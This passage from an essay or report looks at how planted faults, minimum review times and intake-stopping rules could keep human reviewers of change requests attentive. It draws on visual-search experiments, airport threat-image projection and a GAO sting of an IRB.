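The same 2026 paper reports four experiments on whether planted targets improve detection or only measure it. In one, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, 10 per cent of which contained a T. About half the students also got 50 images with a planted T, scattered among the others. The rest got 50 extra images in a separate block halfway through, and only half of those images contained a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary images than they did without the extra ones. False alarms stayed rare, so the students weren't just answering "yes" more often.

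In an experiment that tracked eye movements, students found 68 per cent of the real targets without planted ones and 76 per cent with them, a fairly modest improvement. The improvement applied mainly to targets like the planted ones. When students had to look for both Ts and Os but all the planted targets were Ts, they got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target that the researchers planted most often, which may explain this result.

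Engineers might respond in the same way. If a plant keeps inserting wrong pressure ratings as test faults, its reviewers may learn to check pressure ratings but still miss a blocked relief path. Nobody has tested this on change requests, where reviewers look for a flaw in the reasoning more often than for a shape. But the possibility is a good reason to vary the faults and to base some of them on real accidents.

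Planted targets helped even when nobody told the students about them afterwards, but feedback still seems worth giving. Students who got feedback found more targets overall, though their advantage was not reliably larger in the sessions with planted targets, so they may have been better searchers to begin with.

It would take many planted faults to keep reviewers attentive. In the first experiment, planted targets raised the share of images containing a target from 10 to 25 per cent. A plant with 800 requests, 16 of them faulty, would have to add about 245 fake requests to reach 25 per cent. If the reviewers had no extra time, the average review would fall from 3 minutes to 2.3, and they would catch 1.2 real faults instead of 1.5. To catch as many real faults as before, they would have to find faults about 31 per cent faster. Measuring the catch rate alone takes far fewer planted faults.

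The fakes also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate a sample of projected images in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, because some contain visual artifacts or unlikely scenes. If reviewers can tell a test by how it looks, a high score proves little. They could spot a fake change request the same way if it was for a pump that isn't on the drawings.

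Even an occasional seeded test can expose problems with review that a board's statements about quality hide. Coast IRB, the board that approved GAO's fictitious device, said on its website that it performed a "triple check" for quality. The Food and Drug Administration later found that Coast had violated several rules protecting research subjects, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

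### When to stop accepting requests

A stopping rule closes intake when reviewers fall too far behind. For example, a plant that can properly review 80 requests a month might stop accepting new ones when 40 are waiting. If reviewers keep up that pace, no accepted request waits more than about two weeks.

The plant also needs a minimum average review time, because reviewers can clear any queue by skimming. With a minimum of 15 minutes per request, 40 hours of review time a month covers at most 160 requests. Reviewers could meet this minimum without reading by leaving files open on their screens, so it would be useful to test them occasionally with requests that contain deliberate faults.

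None of the plants, permit offices or research boards in the earlier cases stopped accepting work when its backlog or time per request crossed a set limit, though other organisations may well do so. Northwestern's cap comes closest, since a full meeting accepts no more projects, but the university sends additional projects to another board instead of turning them away. STOC and ICLR set their limits per author, so neither conference stops accepting papers when its reviewers reach capacity.

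Airport screening stops the reviewer instead. A screener whose monthly score on planted threats falls below a set standard must attend remedial training. The advantage is that the rule responds to missed threats rather than to time, but good reviewers can fail a small test by chance. Suppose a screener normally catches 70 per cent of planted threats, sees ten a month and must catch at least five. That screener has about a 5 per cent chance of failing in any month, and a 44 per cent chance of failing at least once in a year. More tests, or a score averaged over several months, would make the rule fairer.

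At a plant, the hardest part of a halt would be handling the exceptions. Some requests are for urgent safety repairs, and delaying those could cause the accident the review is supposed to prevent. But people will use an emergency route for other things, as they did at Irving Oil. In the UK financial records, emergency changes made up 3 to 5 per cent of the total, but almost 20 per cent at some firms. A halt would make the emergency route more tempting, so somebody outside the requesting department should decide what qualifies.

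Laboratories where AI plans the experiments could enforce a halt more easily. The scheduling software could stop loading plates while too many designs are waiting for review, and most plates could be delayed with no loss except time. But the limit on waiting designs probably won't last long if the manager responsible for keeping the robots busy can also raise it.
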